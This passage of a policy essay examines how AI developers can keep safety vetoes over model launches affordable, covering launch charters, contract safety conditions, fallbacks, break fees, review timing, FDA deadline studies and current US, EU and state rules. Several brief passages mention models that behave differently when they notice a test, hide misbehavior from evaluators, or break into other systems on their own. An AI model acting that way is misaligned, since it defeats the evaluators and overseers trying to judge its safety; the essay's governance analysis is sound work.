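4. The committee may exempt a model once early tests show that it is far below every danger threshold.
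5. Only the committee may grant other exceptions. Management must ask in writing beforehand and estimate how much the exception would add to the cost of refusing the model.
6. If someone breaks the rule, the company must withdraw the promise within two working days and tell everyone who received it. The committee may not clear the model for the next 30 days, and the executive responsible loses that year's bonus.

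The second clause is based on the tenants' situation in *Save Tara*. Once customers have left an older model and the company has shut it down, vetoing the new one leaves them with neither.

The committee grants exceptions instead of the chief executive, because a chief executive who wants to launch would have the same conflict of interest as West Hollywood's city manager. The committee should also keep a running total, for each model, of how much the exceptions are estimated to add to the veto price, because ten exceptions that each add $5 million are as bad as one that adds $50 million but are much easier to approve.

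The penalties for a breach need to fall partly on individuals, since stockholders would bear most of a fine on the company. The 30-day wait removes any time the company might have gained by announcing early, but customers may have to wait for a model that turns out to be safe. A committee that could waive the wait would soon face pressure to do so, which is a reason to make the wait automatic.

A charter can't cancel a customer's contract. American law generally holds a company to a deal if the customer reasonably believed that the sales manager had authority to make it. The courts could cancel the approvals in *Save Tara* because a statute required the review to come first. Where no such statute applies, a company could put the restriction in its standard terms, so that customers know a salesperson can't promise a model that hasn't passed review. If a salesperson promises one anyway and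 the customer has a valid claim, the company will have to pay.

### Ways around the rule

Leaks are hard to control. In December 2025 The Verge reported a likely date for GPT-5.2 before OpenAI had announced one. Under the charter, OpenAI could have said only that it hadn't cleared the model and had no date to announce. Customers would have had less reason to rely on the report, and OpenAI would have had no promise to break. An executive could also leak a date to pressure the committee. The rule should treat an authorized leak as an announcement, although it would often be impossible to prove who authorized it.

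Vague teasers are easier to judge if the committee asks whether a reasonable customer would change their plans because of one. A chart of a new model's test scores probably passes in a research paper, but it fails if it appears under the words "coming soon". In August 2026 OpenAI wrote that it would eventually release Astra. Even without a date, that statement would have broken the rule because it promised a release. OpenAI's warning that month about the model's possible cyber abilities would have been allowed, and a rule that discouraged such warnings would do more harm than good.

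Large customers can take many months to choose a supplier, so sales staff would object to waiting for clearance. Following the insurer exception in drug law, the company could let them discuss a provisional schedule with professional buyers who understand that the product may never arrive. They can also sell access to the company's best cleared model, whichever that is. A buyer who insists on a particular uncleared model would have to wait or ask for an exception, unless the company allows contracts with a safety condition.

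Competition is the most serious difficulty with this rule, which would have prevented Google from announcing Bard just before Microsoft's Bing event. The average benefit of announcing early seems small, judging by the share-price studies. But the benefit could still be large in the cases that matter most, such as when an announcement persuades customers to wait instead of signing with a rival.

A law could bind every developer, but it would be hard to write one as strict as the charter. A ban on announcing launch dates would restrict truthful speech. Under *Central Hudson Gas & Electric v. Public Service Commission* (1980), the First Amendment requires the government to show that a restriction on truthful advertising directly serves a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary. A law requiring a safety clause in delivery contracts would be easier to defend because it regulates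 business deals, not speech. Legislators would therefore probably end up with something like the merger-style rule, and a company that wanted vetoes to be as easy to use as under a full ban would have to adopt the remaining restrictions itself.

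## Launch terms that keep a veto affordable

A company that won't ban early commitments can still write them so that a refusal costs less. The hypothetical developer has a veto price of $200 million on a model that might cause $2 billion of harm, so its reviewers refuse only if they think the chance of a preventable harm is above 10%. They think it is 5%, so they will refuse only if the veto price falls below $100 million. None of the usual contract or launch terms lowers it that far alone.

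### Making delivery depend on clearance

Under a safety condition, the developer has to deliver a model only if the model receives clearance. In plain English, the clause might read:

> The supplier must deliver the new model only if its safety committee clears that model in writing. The committee may refuse, delay or restrict clearance for any safety reason it honestly holds, and the supplier owes the customer nothing for that decision. In the meantime, the supplier will provide its best cleared model at that model's price. If the committee has not cleared the new model within six months of the planned delivery date, the customer may end the contract and recover any money it paid in advance. This clause does not excuse delays from any other cause.

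Like the merger-style rule, the clause removes the $80 million in penalties, which lowers the cost of a veto to $120 million. Customers can still leave, and few would sign without a right to leave eventually. Even a conditional deal can build momentum that makes it hard to refuse, as the California court warned in *Save Tara*.

The last sentence protects customers from a developer that tries to pass off an engineering delay as a safety delay. American courts also generally don't let a company use an unmet condition as an excuse if the company wrongfully caused the condition to fail.

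The contract has to name who grants clearance. If it is the chief executive, a customer may suspect that business reasons will influence the decision. At OpenAI the natural choice is the board's Safety and Security Committee. At Anthropic the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide, but according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026), the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the risk report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on other companies' systems posing similar risks anyway. An Anthropic contract would need to list which of these approvals count.

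The customer contract should also cover cases where a model is cleared for release without some of its abilities. OpenAI held back GPT-6 Astra's most advanced cyber abilities from most users, so a customer who had ordered the model for those abilities would have received it without them.

Customers may want a discount for giving up a right to compensation. Under the original contracts, each of the 20 customers could collect up to $4 million if the model was ten weeks late. A customer who sees a one-in-ten chance that the reviewers will refuse the launch and cause such a delay loses $400,000 on average by accepting the safety condition, which is 1% of its annual price. If every customer gets that much off, the developer gives up $8 million whether or not the reviewers refuse, so the discount doesn't add to the veto price.

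Some customers will ask for more because they may take the clause as a hint that something is wrong with the model, which the developer knows better than they do. A developer can avoid giving that impression by putting the same clause in every contract.

Some customers may easily accept terms that allow for delay. In *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, Hayes, Jolson and colleagues advise companies not to plan products on the assumption that a new model will be available on its first day, and to leave room for delays in contracts with their own customers. Their advice responds to a June 2026 order that set up a voluntary federal review of the most advanced models before release. A customer who follows this advice has already prepared for the kind of delay that a safety veto causes.

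### Promising the best cleared model

A contract for the developer's best cleared model, rather than a named one, survives a veto because an older model fulfills it.

A contract for the best available model would also have helped in June 2026, when the US government's order took Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models offline for 19 days, according to Weiss Ratings' investor newsletter *Anthropic’s $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed*. Anthropic could have supplied an older model under such a contract, but a customer with a contract for Fable alone would have had nothing to use.

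A contract that promises a developer's "best" model needs to define "best." Anthropic offered Mythos only to approved customers, so a business without approval might have argued that such a contract entitled it to Mythos. The simplest solution is to promise the most capable model that the developer offers to all customers of the same type. Customers also need notice before the developer switches them to a new model, because the change can break software they built on the old one.

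The arrangement works poorly for a buyer who needs one particular new ability, such as a company planning a product around it, because the developer can fulfill the contract without ever supplying that ability.

Hayes and colleagues also suggest that customers design their systems so they can swap one model for another. This reduces the harm a delay does to the customer, but it may not help the developer. A customer who can easily switch to the developer's older model can probably switch to a rival's new one just as easily.

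### Announcing a model without a date

The developer in the example can announce that it is working on a model but wait for clearance before booking the event and the advertising. If the reviewers refuse, it then doesn't have to pay for a second event. That lowers the veto price by $10 million to $110 million and the threshold to 5.5%, so the reviewer whose estimate is 5% still approves the model.

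Marketing staff would dislike working without a fixed launch date. TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review* points out that companies plan AI launches months ahead around their customers and rivals. But staff can write the documentation and film the demonstrations without knowing the date. They can also pay a venue extra for the right to move the event. If that right costs $500,000, the company pays it whatever the reviewers decide, so the fee doesn't make a refusal more expensive.

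An undated announcement still makes a permanent refusal awkward, as OpenAI's statement about Astra does. It also works only if staff keep the date vague in private, since a salesperson who tells 20 customers "probably March" has given a date to the people most likely to plan around it.

### Having a fallback ready

If customers get something useful on the day they expected an upgrade, fewer of them will leave. Suppose the developer has a fallback release ready that halves the $90 million of business it would lose to a rival. The reviewer now refuses the model:

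| Terms in place | Veto price | Threshold | Decision at 5% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | $200 million | 10% | Approve |
| Safety condition | $120 million | 6% | Approve |
| Safety condition and undated announcement | $110 million | 5.5% | Approve |
| Both of these and a fallback release | $65 million | 3.25% | Refuse |

The developer could announce a date and still get this result, but only with both the safety condition and the fallback, which together lower the cost of a veto to $75 million.

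With the other terms in place, the fallback would change the decision even if it saved only a little more than $10 million of the $90 million, which is less than the example assumes. But a reviewer who puts the chance of harm at 2% would still approve the model. The same reviewer would refuse under a full ban on early commitments.

OpenAI had a fallback for GPT-4o, an earlier version that its testers had already examined. A fallback can affect the reviewers' decision about a new model only if, before they decide, it has its own clearance and the company has enough computers to run it. It must also lack whatever worried the reviewers, and a slightly older version of the same model may have the same problem.

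How much business a fallback saves depends on what customers want. George Ng, who runs technology at the content moderation company GGWP, told TechTarget that delays would have little effect on uses such as document review, because businesses already have very capable models for them. He expected cybersecurity and defense customers to be more sensitive to delays. A fallback may not satisfy those customers, because reviewers may have refused the new model for its cyber abilities, which no safe fallback can match.

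Hayes and colleagues note that if the next release fixes a known security flaw, holding it back leaves customers with the flaw for longer, and smaller companies may have to divert engineers to build workarounds. A developer should therefore be able to fix the older model without releasing the new one.

### Giving defenders a head start

A limited release may sometimes be safer than no release. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) studies a game in which the developer of a model that is good at finding software flaws can release it to everyone, withhold it from everyone, or give it to defenders some weeks before everyone else.

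Defenders have to find a flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it, and users then take about nine weeks to install it. Attackers only have to find the flaw and build a way to exploit it, or work backwards from the patch once it ships. Each step has a certain chance of success every week. Landolt and colleagues estimated those chances for Claude Opus 4.6 and the more capable Claude Mythos Preview. For a single flaw, their estimates imply the following average times, leaving out attacks that start from a patch:

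| Who gets Mythos | Attackers can exploit the flaw | Defenders ship a patch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone | 7 weeks | 10 weeks |
| Nobody | 12 weeks | 13 weeks |
| Defenders first | 12 weeks | 10 weeks |

On average, attackers finish first when both sides have the same model, whether old or new, and defenders finish first only if they have the better model.

In the full calculation, which included two flaws and a penalty for every week of delay, the best head start for defenders was 24 weeks. It reduced attack frequency to 0.27, from 0.34 under a full release. Landolt and colleagues also ran the calculation with one flaw for four pairs of successive models, varying the estimated abilities at random. Early access for defenders was the best choice in 80% to 95% of these runs, depending on the pair.

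Landolt and colleagues assume that defenders can see exactly how far the attackers have got, that attackers gain whatever defenders lose, and that attackers can't steal or borrow the new model during the head start. The game covers one release and has no rival developers. A panel of simulated experts, all running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1, estimated the chances of success from test results. Nobody has measured the weekly cost of delay, so they tried a range of values and chose one from the middle.

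The biggest problem with the 24-week figure is probably that it leaves out rivals. Other companies updated their leading models in the same week that OpenAI launched Astra, and a public release of a similar model would give attackers the same abilities and end defenders' head start. The figure is therefore much less reliable than the general point that defenders need time with a better model.

Anthropic's handling of Mythos Preview followed this order. According to Landolt and colleagues, Mozilla used early access to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox before the public release. On June 2, 2026, Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organizations in over 15 countries while still withholding the model from the public, TechTarget reported. The Firefox fixes show that defenders can use a head start, although nobody knows how many attacks the fixes prevented.

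The argument for a limited release doesn't apply to every danger. If reviewers fear that a model will break into other systems on its own, giving it to 150 organizations still exposes all of them. And nobody can protect people against a new disease as quickly as a company can patch a browser. Reviewers under strong pressure not to veto may be tempted to choose a limited release in such cases anyway, because it brings in some revenue and disappoints fewer people than a veto would.

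### Pricing a refusal in advance

Companies planning a merger often agree beforehand on a break fee, which one will pay the other if regulators stop the deal. Adobe paid Figma a $1 billion break fee (Nylen and Ford, 2023, *Adobe to pay Figma a $1B breakup fee*). Under the terms in Adobe's securities filing, reproduced in iClarified's *Adobe Abandons $20 Billion Acquisition of Figma*, Adobe owed the fee if antitrust approvals were still missing when the deal ended, either at its deadline or because of an antitrust prohibition.

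The fee was 5% of the purchase price. It compensated Figma for 15 months of waiting, and Adobe knew from the start how much it would owe if regulators refused to approve the deal.

An AI developer could similarly replace weekly penalties with one fixed fee. Customers who won't accept a bare safety condition might accept a fee, and the developer would know the maximum it could owe. In the example, with the other terms already in place, a fee of up to about $1.7 million per customer would keep the veto price just below $100 million, and the reviewer at 5% would still refuse the model.

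A discount keeps a veto more affordable than a fee paid after a refusal, even if customers value the two equally. A customer who expects a refusal one time in ten might be equally happy with $400,000 off the price or $4 million after a refusal. But 20 fees of $4 million would raise the cost of a veto back to $145 million, and the reviewer would approve the model.

If customers insist on a fee, the developer can offer free use of an older model instead of cash. This costs the developer much less if it has spare computers.

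### A budget for delay

Sharma, who works on international standards for AI, recommends that companies "fund the pause". Before the board approves a launch, the chief financial officer would model a 90-day delay, estimating which computing bills would continue, what the company would still owe its customers, and how the delay would affect its cash, investor forecasts and staff pay. Sharma chose 90 days as a stress test, not as a standard length for every delay.

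By the time a board approves a launch, sales staff may already have signed the contracts. The exercise would be more useful before they start negotiating, when the company can still change the terms.

The developer in the example loses $65 million from the delay whether or not it has a reserve. But a reserve can keep the delay from causing a default, which could cost far more. Allowing for a delay in the forecast also helps, because a refusal then doesn't mean missing a target that investors are watching.

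The budget should cover computers that would otherwise sit idle. Mills reported that Anthropic told investors it had underestimated its computing needs before, and that overestimating them could leave it paying for expensive equipment it barely uses. During a delay, a developer could use some of the idle computers to run more safety tests or the fallback.

Managers who are short of money will be tempted to spend the reserve on something else, so the board should have to approve any other use. A 90-day budget could also become an unofficial limit, and reviewers who need 120 days could come under pressure to finish in 90.

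A company that can afford to wait may still choose not to. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced its commitment to pause if its protections weren't ready, as Williams and Freund describe in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The July 2026 version of the policy kept Anthropic's argument against pausing unilaterally, which applies even to a company with a financial reserve.

### Pay that doesn't depend on the launch

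Suppose an executive will get a $2 million bonus if a model ships by the end of June. A veto in June would cost the executive $2 million and save the company the same amount, so the executive has a reason to oppose a delay that the company could easily afford.

The board can refuse to approve bonuses for meeting a launch date. Annual revenue targets can also make executives resist a veto, since missing one launch can mean missing the year's target. If the safety committee holds a model back for 60 days, the board could give executives 60 more days to reach the target. The board should count only the days after the committee receives a complete release candidate, so that executives can't blame safety reviewers for late engineering.

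A salesperson who earns a commission on any signed contract also has an incentive to drop the safety condition if a customer objects to it. The company can remove that incentive by paying commission only on contracts that include the condition.

Shares are harder to deal with. If a delay lowers the share price by 1%, which is close to the lowest estimate in the studies of product delays, an executive who owns $200 million of the company's stock loses $2 million. Executives who must hold their shares for several years have less reason to worry about a brief fall, but they would still lose money if the delay let a rival take customers permanently.

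## How long review should last and when it should start

Making it easier to refuse a launch helps only if reviewers have time to find out whether they should. OpenAI's framework sets no minimum review period, and the company's main tests of GPT-4o's dangers took one week. A timing rule has to specify what starts the review period, what stops or restarts it, and what happens to the model when time runs out.

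### Starting the clock

The review period should start when reviewers have a fixed release candidate and all the evidence they need to judge it. Engineers should hand over the tools, answer filters and system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model) along with the weights, because the same weights can behave quite differently with new tools, a weaker filter or a new prompt. They should also record a digital fingerprint of each file, so that anyone can later check whether the company shipped what the reviewers judged.

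If the review period starts when the model arrives, even without test results, managers can use it up by delivering the results late. To prevent this, before training ends, the company and its reviewers can agree on a list of required tests. Reviewers then get, say, two working days to check the submitted results against the list, and the review period starts only if nothing is missing. Reviewers should have to name whatever is missing, so that they can't stall a model they dislike by calling every submission incomplete.

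The FDA does something similar. It has 60 days to reject a drug application that is too incomplete to review, and since 2012 its review clock for drugs with new active ingredients has started only after those 60 days.

### Stopping and restarting it

When a required test turns out to be missing or broken, the clock can simply stop until the company supplies a good one.

If a model changes during review, the earlier results describe a different version, which is a reason to start the review again. But engineers often make these changes to fix flaws that testers have found. If every fix required a full restart, some engineers would persuade themselves that a flaw was harmless to avoid restarting.

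One compromise is to restart the review clock only if engineers retrain the model substantially or give it new abilities. After a smaller change, the clock keeps running, but reviewers get at least ten working days with the final version. Reviewers should decide which kind of change it is, because the engineers have a launch date to meet. The FDA also avoids full restarts. If a company submits a major amendment during a review, the agency can extend its deadline by three months.

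### When time runs out

Under release by default, the model may ship unless reviewers object in time. In American merger review, for example, companies may complete a deal if the antitrust agencies do nothing during the waiting period. This rule protects companies from reviewers who never decide, but it also lets late or confusing evidence help the side that wants to go ahead.

The alternative is to bar release until reviewers clear the model. The FDA applies this rule to drugs, which stay off the market even if the agency misses its deadline. Managers then have a reason to deliver complete evidence early, because late evidence delays the launch. But reviewers can block a model by doing nothing, without ever having to defend a refusal. A company can prevent this by requiring reviewers to answer in writing when the review period ends. They must clear the model, refuse it with reasons, or extend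 the review to finish tests that they name.

### One review under three rules

Suppose a developer plans a launch for Monday, May 3, 2027, and allows 20 working days for review. Engineers deliver the model on April 5, but the results of its cyberattack tests don't arrive until April 12. On April 21 the engineers make a small change to fix a flaw.

| Clock rule | Review ends | Working days with the cyberattack results | Working days with the final version |
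| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starts when the model arrives and never stops | April 30 | 15 | 8 |
| Starts when the evidence is complete, with at least 10 days for the final version | May 7 | 20 | 13 |
| Starts when the evidence is complete and restarts after any change | May 18 | 27 | 20 |

Under the first rule, the launch can go ahead on May 3. The engineers' lateness has left the reviewers with less than half their planned time with the final version, without any consequence for the company. If release is also the default, a reviewer who is still unsure on April 30 has to find grounds for an objection that day.

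The second rule moves the launch to May 10 at the earliest. Most of that delay comes from the late test results. If they had arrived with the model, the review would have ended on May 4. The third rule moves the launch to May 19. It gives reviewers the most time, but it also gives engineers a strong reason not to fix the flaw.

If the company has already promised customers a May 3 launch, a strict review clock can lead managers to pressure reviewers to accept an incomplete file or call a large change small. Banning early commitments would avoid this.

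### How long testers actually get

In April 2025 the *Financial Times*, citing eight people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI had recently given its staff and outside groups only days to test new models (*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025). Some testers had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*.

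OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, then its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. The newspaper had also reported that OpenAI tested intermediate versions of its models, known as checkpoints, and a former technical employee called this bad practice. OpenAI said the checkpoints were nearly identical to the versions it released, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*.

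Automation does speed up tests that already exist, because a computer can run a thousand of them overnight. It doesn't help much when a model has a new ability that no one has yet worked out how to measure. The Decoder also reported that OpenAI had run some of its most demanding tests, which involve extra training to bring out dangerous biological skills, only on older and less capable models.

Companies sometimes publish how long outside testers had to test a model before release. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a blog post by miclchen, collects these figures from safety reports. Miclchen used an AI model for most of the research and spot-checked the results, so individual entries may be wrong.

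| Model | Outside tester | Time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | METR | 7 days |
| o3 (April 2025) | METR | 15 days according to OpenAI, three weeks according to METR |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | UK AI Security Institute, a government body | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio, a biosecurity group | 8 days |

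The *Financial Times* story came out just before the launch of o3. METR had two or three weeks with that model, which suggests that not every tester was as rushed as the newspaper's sources. The table can't show whether testing has become shorter overall, because it mixes different testers and leaves out models whose makers published no figure.

A short review period can leave gaps in the evidence. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, had early access to Opus 4.6 but gave no formal assessment because it expected the experiments it needed to take a long time. A missing assessment can pause the review period if the rules require a complete file, but if models are released by default, it has the same effect as an assessment that found no problems.

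Some testers made similar complaints in July 2026, telling Axios for *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that they were getting far less time than before, sometimes days instead of weeks. Testers often share a single connection to the model and quickly reach its usage limit, so a week of access may allow much less than a week of testing. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, pointed out that companies give access voluntarily and "you have to stay on their good side". Testers who depend on a company's goodwill may complain less in public than they would like.

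### What more time buys and what it costs

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign to help show they comply with the EU's AI Act, contains the clearest standard for testing time. It describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most serious risks and most testing methods.

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, compared that standard with what companies do. They found no company that appeared to have given outside testers more than 20 business days, and they cite two Claude models whose testers had about a week. They argue that with three weeks or less, testers can use existing tools to find obvious weaknesses but usually can't design new tests, adapt old ones or repeat those that fail. They base this judgment on published reports and conversations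 with experts. Nobody seems to have measured how much more testers find when they have four weeks with the same model instead of one.

Longer access also has drawbacks. Charnock and colleagues note that a company needs staff to supervise the outside testers and may have to delay its release. The model may also change so much during the 20 days that the testers describe a version nobody will use. Charnock and colleagues suggest standard terms to shorten negotiations and a single employee to coordinate each evaluation.

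Companies can also partly make up for a short review period by giving testers deeper access. If testers can see how likely the model was to produce each possible word, they need fewer runs to get a reliable result. Extra documents help less, because testers with only a few days don't have time to read them.

How long a review should last depends on how fast testing finds danger. The hypothetical model with a 5% chance of causing $2 billion of harm has an expected harm of $100 million. Suppose each week of testing finds half of the remaining danger and engineers fix whatever the testers find. The first week then prevents $50 million of expected harm, the second $25 million, the third $12.5 million, the fourth $6.25 million and the fifth about $3.1 million. If each week of delay costs $5 million in sales, the review should stop after four weeks, because a fifth would cost more than the harm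 it prevents.

Now suppose the developer has signed the 20 customer contracts and owes a total of $8 million for each week of delay. A week of testing past the delivery date now costs $13 million, so the third week is no longer worth its cost. The contracts have cut the worthwhile review from four weeks to two without changing any rule about reviews. These numbers are invented, and real testing could find dangers much more slowly, especially in models that behave differently when they notice a test.

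### What deadlines did to drug reviews

Better evidence about reviewers under time pressure comes from the FDA. In 1992 Congress let the agency collect large fees from drug companies, and in return the agency promised to decide on most applications by a deadline. The deadline was six months for drugs that filled an important medical need and 12 months, later cut to ten, for others.

Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) compared drugs that the FDA approved just before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. They counted a drug as having a serious safety problem if it later left the market for safety reasons or received a black-box warning, the FDA's strongest. In the original version of the paper, 14% of the drugs approved just before a deadline had such a problem, compared with 3% of the others.

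The FDA responded that no law forced it to meet its deadlines and that it wouldn't approve a drug that wasn't ready, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. Its staff then found errors in the data. Carpenter admitted omitting four or five black-box warnings but said that the FDA's own records had missed many as well. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the corrected figures, which cover drugs approved from 1993 to 2005:

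| | Approved near a deadline | Approved at other times |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Drugs | 88 | 226 |
| Later had a serious safety problem | 15% | 5% |
| Approximate number with a problem | 13 | 11 |

The correction reduced the difference from almost fivefold to threefold. That is still large, though it depends on only about two dozen drugs.

In a follow-up, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) first checked whether deadlines changed when the FDA made decisions, using data on 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008. Under the six-month deadline, a drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth, and almost 12 times as likely as in the eighth. Before the deadline existed, approval had been less likely in the sixth month than in the fourth or eighth. When the standard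 deadline moved from 12 months to ten, the peak in approvals moved with it.

They then looked at the safety of 337 drugs approved after the deadlines began. For those approved in the last two months before a deadline, the odds of a later black-box warning were 3.3 times as high as for the others, and the odds of a withdrawal for safety reasons were 6.9 times as high.

The pattern could also arise because difficult drugs take longer to review and are more dangerous. This probably explains less of the pattern than it seems to, because the comparison group includes drugs approved after the deadline, which took even longer to review. Carpenter and colleagues also adjusted for each drug's target disease, novelty and priority. But drugs weren't randomly assigned to deadlines, so an unmeasured difference could remain.

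The FDA had the safer default, since no drug could reach the market without its approval. Deadlines still seem to have affected its decisions, because missing too many could have cost it tens of millions of dollars in fees. Once a deadline had passed, the agency had much less reason to hurry. Carpenter and colleagues point out that a missed deadline is immediately visible to everyone, while the damage from a poor decision is uncertain and may take years to appear. They suspect that the last steps of review suffered most, such as discussing risks with outside advisers and writing warnings for the label.

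Reviewers may hurry even without a penalty for finishing late. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021) found in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* that drug approvals around the world surge in December, at the ends of months and before major holidays, and that drugs approved in those periods were associated with more hospitalizations and deaths. In a summary for the Cato Institute, they proposed spreading approvals more evenly over the year, or giving some drugs approved in busy periods a second review before they reach patients.

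An AI company that gives its reviewers a deadline should make it easy for them to take longer. Reviewers shouldn't lose budget, staff or a chance of reappointment because they asked for another week. The company can also avoid ending reviews just before a holiday, the end of a quarter or its developer conference, and have a second group check any clearance given in the last two days of a review.

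Deadlines can bring useful drugs to patients sooner, and Carpenter and colleagues accept that this benefit might outweigh the harm. The case for a hard deadline is usually weaker for an AI model, because customers waiting for an upgrade can keep using the old version, while some patients have no other treatment.

### Reviewing earlier than the release candidate

Several evaluators now argue that testing a finished model comes too late, however long it lasts. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face break-in happened long before the usual tests of a final version. It recommends embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with the same access as employees. Apollo has been preparing to offer this service, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but its point about timing is correct.

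After testing GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) similarly wrote that a traditional test before release can't show whether a later model has only learned to hide its misbehavior, because outsiders would need deep access to the company's internal systems to find that out.

Early review also makes a veto easier to use, because an evaluator can raise a problem three months before launch, before anyone has booked an event or signed a delivery contract. Testers who have already worked with early versions can spend the final review checking what has changed instead of building their tests. But outsiders who spend months inside a company may start to share its hopes for the launch.

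OpenAI required GPT-6 Astra to undergo an alignment evaluation that could block the model before employees used it. In November 2026, the company signed agreements with four independent assessors. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praised the choice of assessors but argued that the agreements fall short of Sam Altman's September promise of employee-level access.

Early review can't replace final review, because engineers keep changing the model. A company needs one clearance before employees start using a model and another, with its own review period, for the release candidate.

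### What current rules require before a launch

The US government's main rule is voluntary. Under an executive order of June 2, 2026, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models have advanced enough cyber abilities to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before a broader release. According to *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), the order rules out a mandatory license or preclearance, but companies that decline to give access may be at a disadvantage when they seek government contracts.

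The order can delay a launch. A company that takes part may have to wait up to 30 days, and GPT-5.6's wider release was held for 13 days after a White House request. But the order doesn't guarantee reviewers even a week.

The White House said on August 3 that it had finalized the framework for these tests, but it didn't disclose the document, the measures it would use or a starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the text was still unpublished on September 10. Without the text, outsiders can't tell what starts the government's review period or whether changing a model restarts it.

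On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a separate White House accord (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). Its four points concentrate on independent audits and internal controls (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The companies later agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum standards for their safety controls by January 31, 2027. They also agreed to aim for a board committee meeting on compliance by the January date.

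The accord's dates don't depend on any model's launch. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline. A company could therefore release a model before its auditor finished without breaking any pledge.

Companies that sign the EU's AI code of practice must give the European Commission's AI Office a Model Report by the time they put a model on the market. The report describes the model's risks and what the company has done about them. A company acting in good faith can send a shorter interim report and complete it within another 15 business days. Companies don't have to wait for the AI Office to approve the report before they launch.

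Two other parts of the code could delay a launch. Companies promise not to release a model until they have judged its risks acceptable, although each company judges this for itself. The 20-business-day standard could add weeks to a schedule, but it applies only to "most" risks and methods, and Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that people can reasonably disagree about what the code requires. The UK institute had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6, about seven months after the EU published the code, which Anthropic had said it would sign. Anthropic's own testers may have had longer.

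California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish a transparency report before or when they release a new frontier model. Large developers must summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how much outside evaluators were involved. The law sets no waiting period between the report and the release.

SB 53 can still strengthen an existing veto. Large developers must follow their own published safety frameworks, and the state can seek up to $1 million for a violation. If a framework forbids release without certain safeguards, reviewers can tell management that launching anyway would break the law. However, a company may rewrite its framework and has 30 days to publish the new version with its reasons, so it could apparently loosen a rule and launch the model before explaining the change.

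New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, imposes similar publication duties and requires no review period before launch. The version the legislature first passed barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Lawmakers removed that ban when they brought the act closer to California's law.
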